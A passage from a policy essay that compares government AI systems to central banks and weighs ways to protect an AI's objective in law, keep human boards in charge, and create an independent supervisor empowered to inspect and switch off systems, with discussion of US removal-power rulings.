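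In the Fed dispute, Cook could sue, and a court kept her in office while it heard the case. An AI system with no legal capacity, such as Diella, can't go to court to defend its independence. A minister who disliked its forecasts wouldn't need to dismiss it, because an engineer could change its objective overnight and leave it nominally in office. In Barro and Gordon's terms, Rogoff's banker would be easy to build, since a developer can write λ = 0.1 into the system, but the public has no reason to believe the promise if the minister can rewrite it the following week.

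A legislature could deal with this by protecting the AI's objective in law, but not the AI itself. Ministers would have to publish any change to the objective, give reasons and win a vote before it took effect, and a human board with the right to sue would enforce the rule. Parliament could still switch the whole system off. This seems better than giving the AI the job security of central bank governors, which is tolerable partly because governors retire.

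The analogy works best if the AI system plays the role of the central bank's forecasting staff. The system would produce the forecasts, and a small board of people with fixed terms would vote on a few important decisions, publish their reasons and appear before the committee. In the flood case, the board could decide what level of risk the sea walls should guard against, and the system could calculate how high they need to be. This would lose some of the speed that makes AI attractive, and the board might come to approve whatever the system recommends. But with eight decisions a year, its members would have weeks to test each forecast, far more time than any caseworker has.

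Governments could also borrow from central banking by leaving AI systems in ordinary departments and creating an independent agency to supervise them. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed international bodies for AI modelled on those that watch for threats to the financial system. They were thinking mainly of companies and rival states, but a government could apply the idea to its own software. The agency would license systems, inspect them and order them to stop, but it would never decide who gets a grant. Its independence would serve a different purpose from a central bank's, because ministers would be tempted to break a promise to switch off a harmful system that saves them money.

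In the United States, such an agency might have trouble staying independent. On the day the Supreme Court protected Cook, it also ruled that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will (Fortune, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed the only exception so far and suggests that the court might look for precedents from the country's founding when considering others. There were national banks in the founders' time, but nothing resembling a supervisor of software. Congress couldn't safely give the job to the Fed either, because the court declined to say that the Fed may take on regulatory powers far removed from monetary policy. Congress could instead house the supervisor within its own branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president can't dismiss. Under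 a 1986 ruling, though, an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so this supervisor could audit a department's AI system and publish its findings but couldn't order the department to turn the system off.
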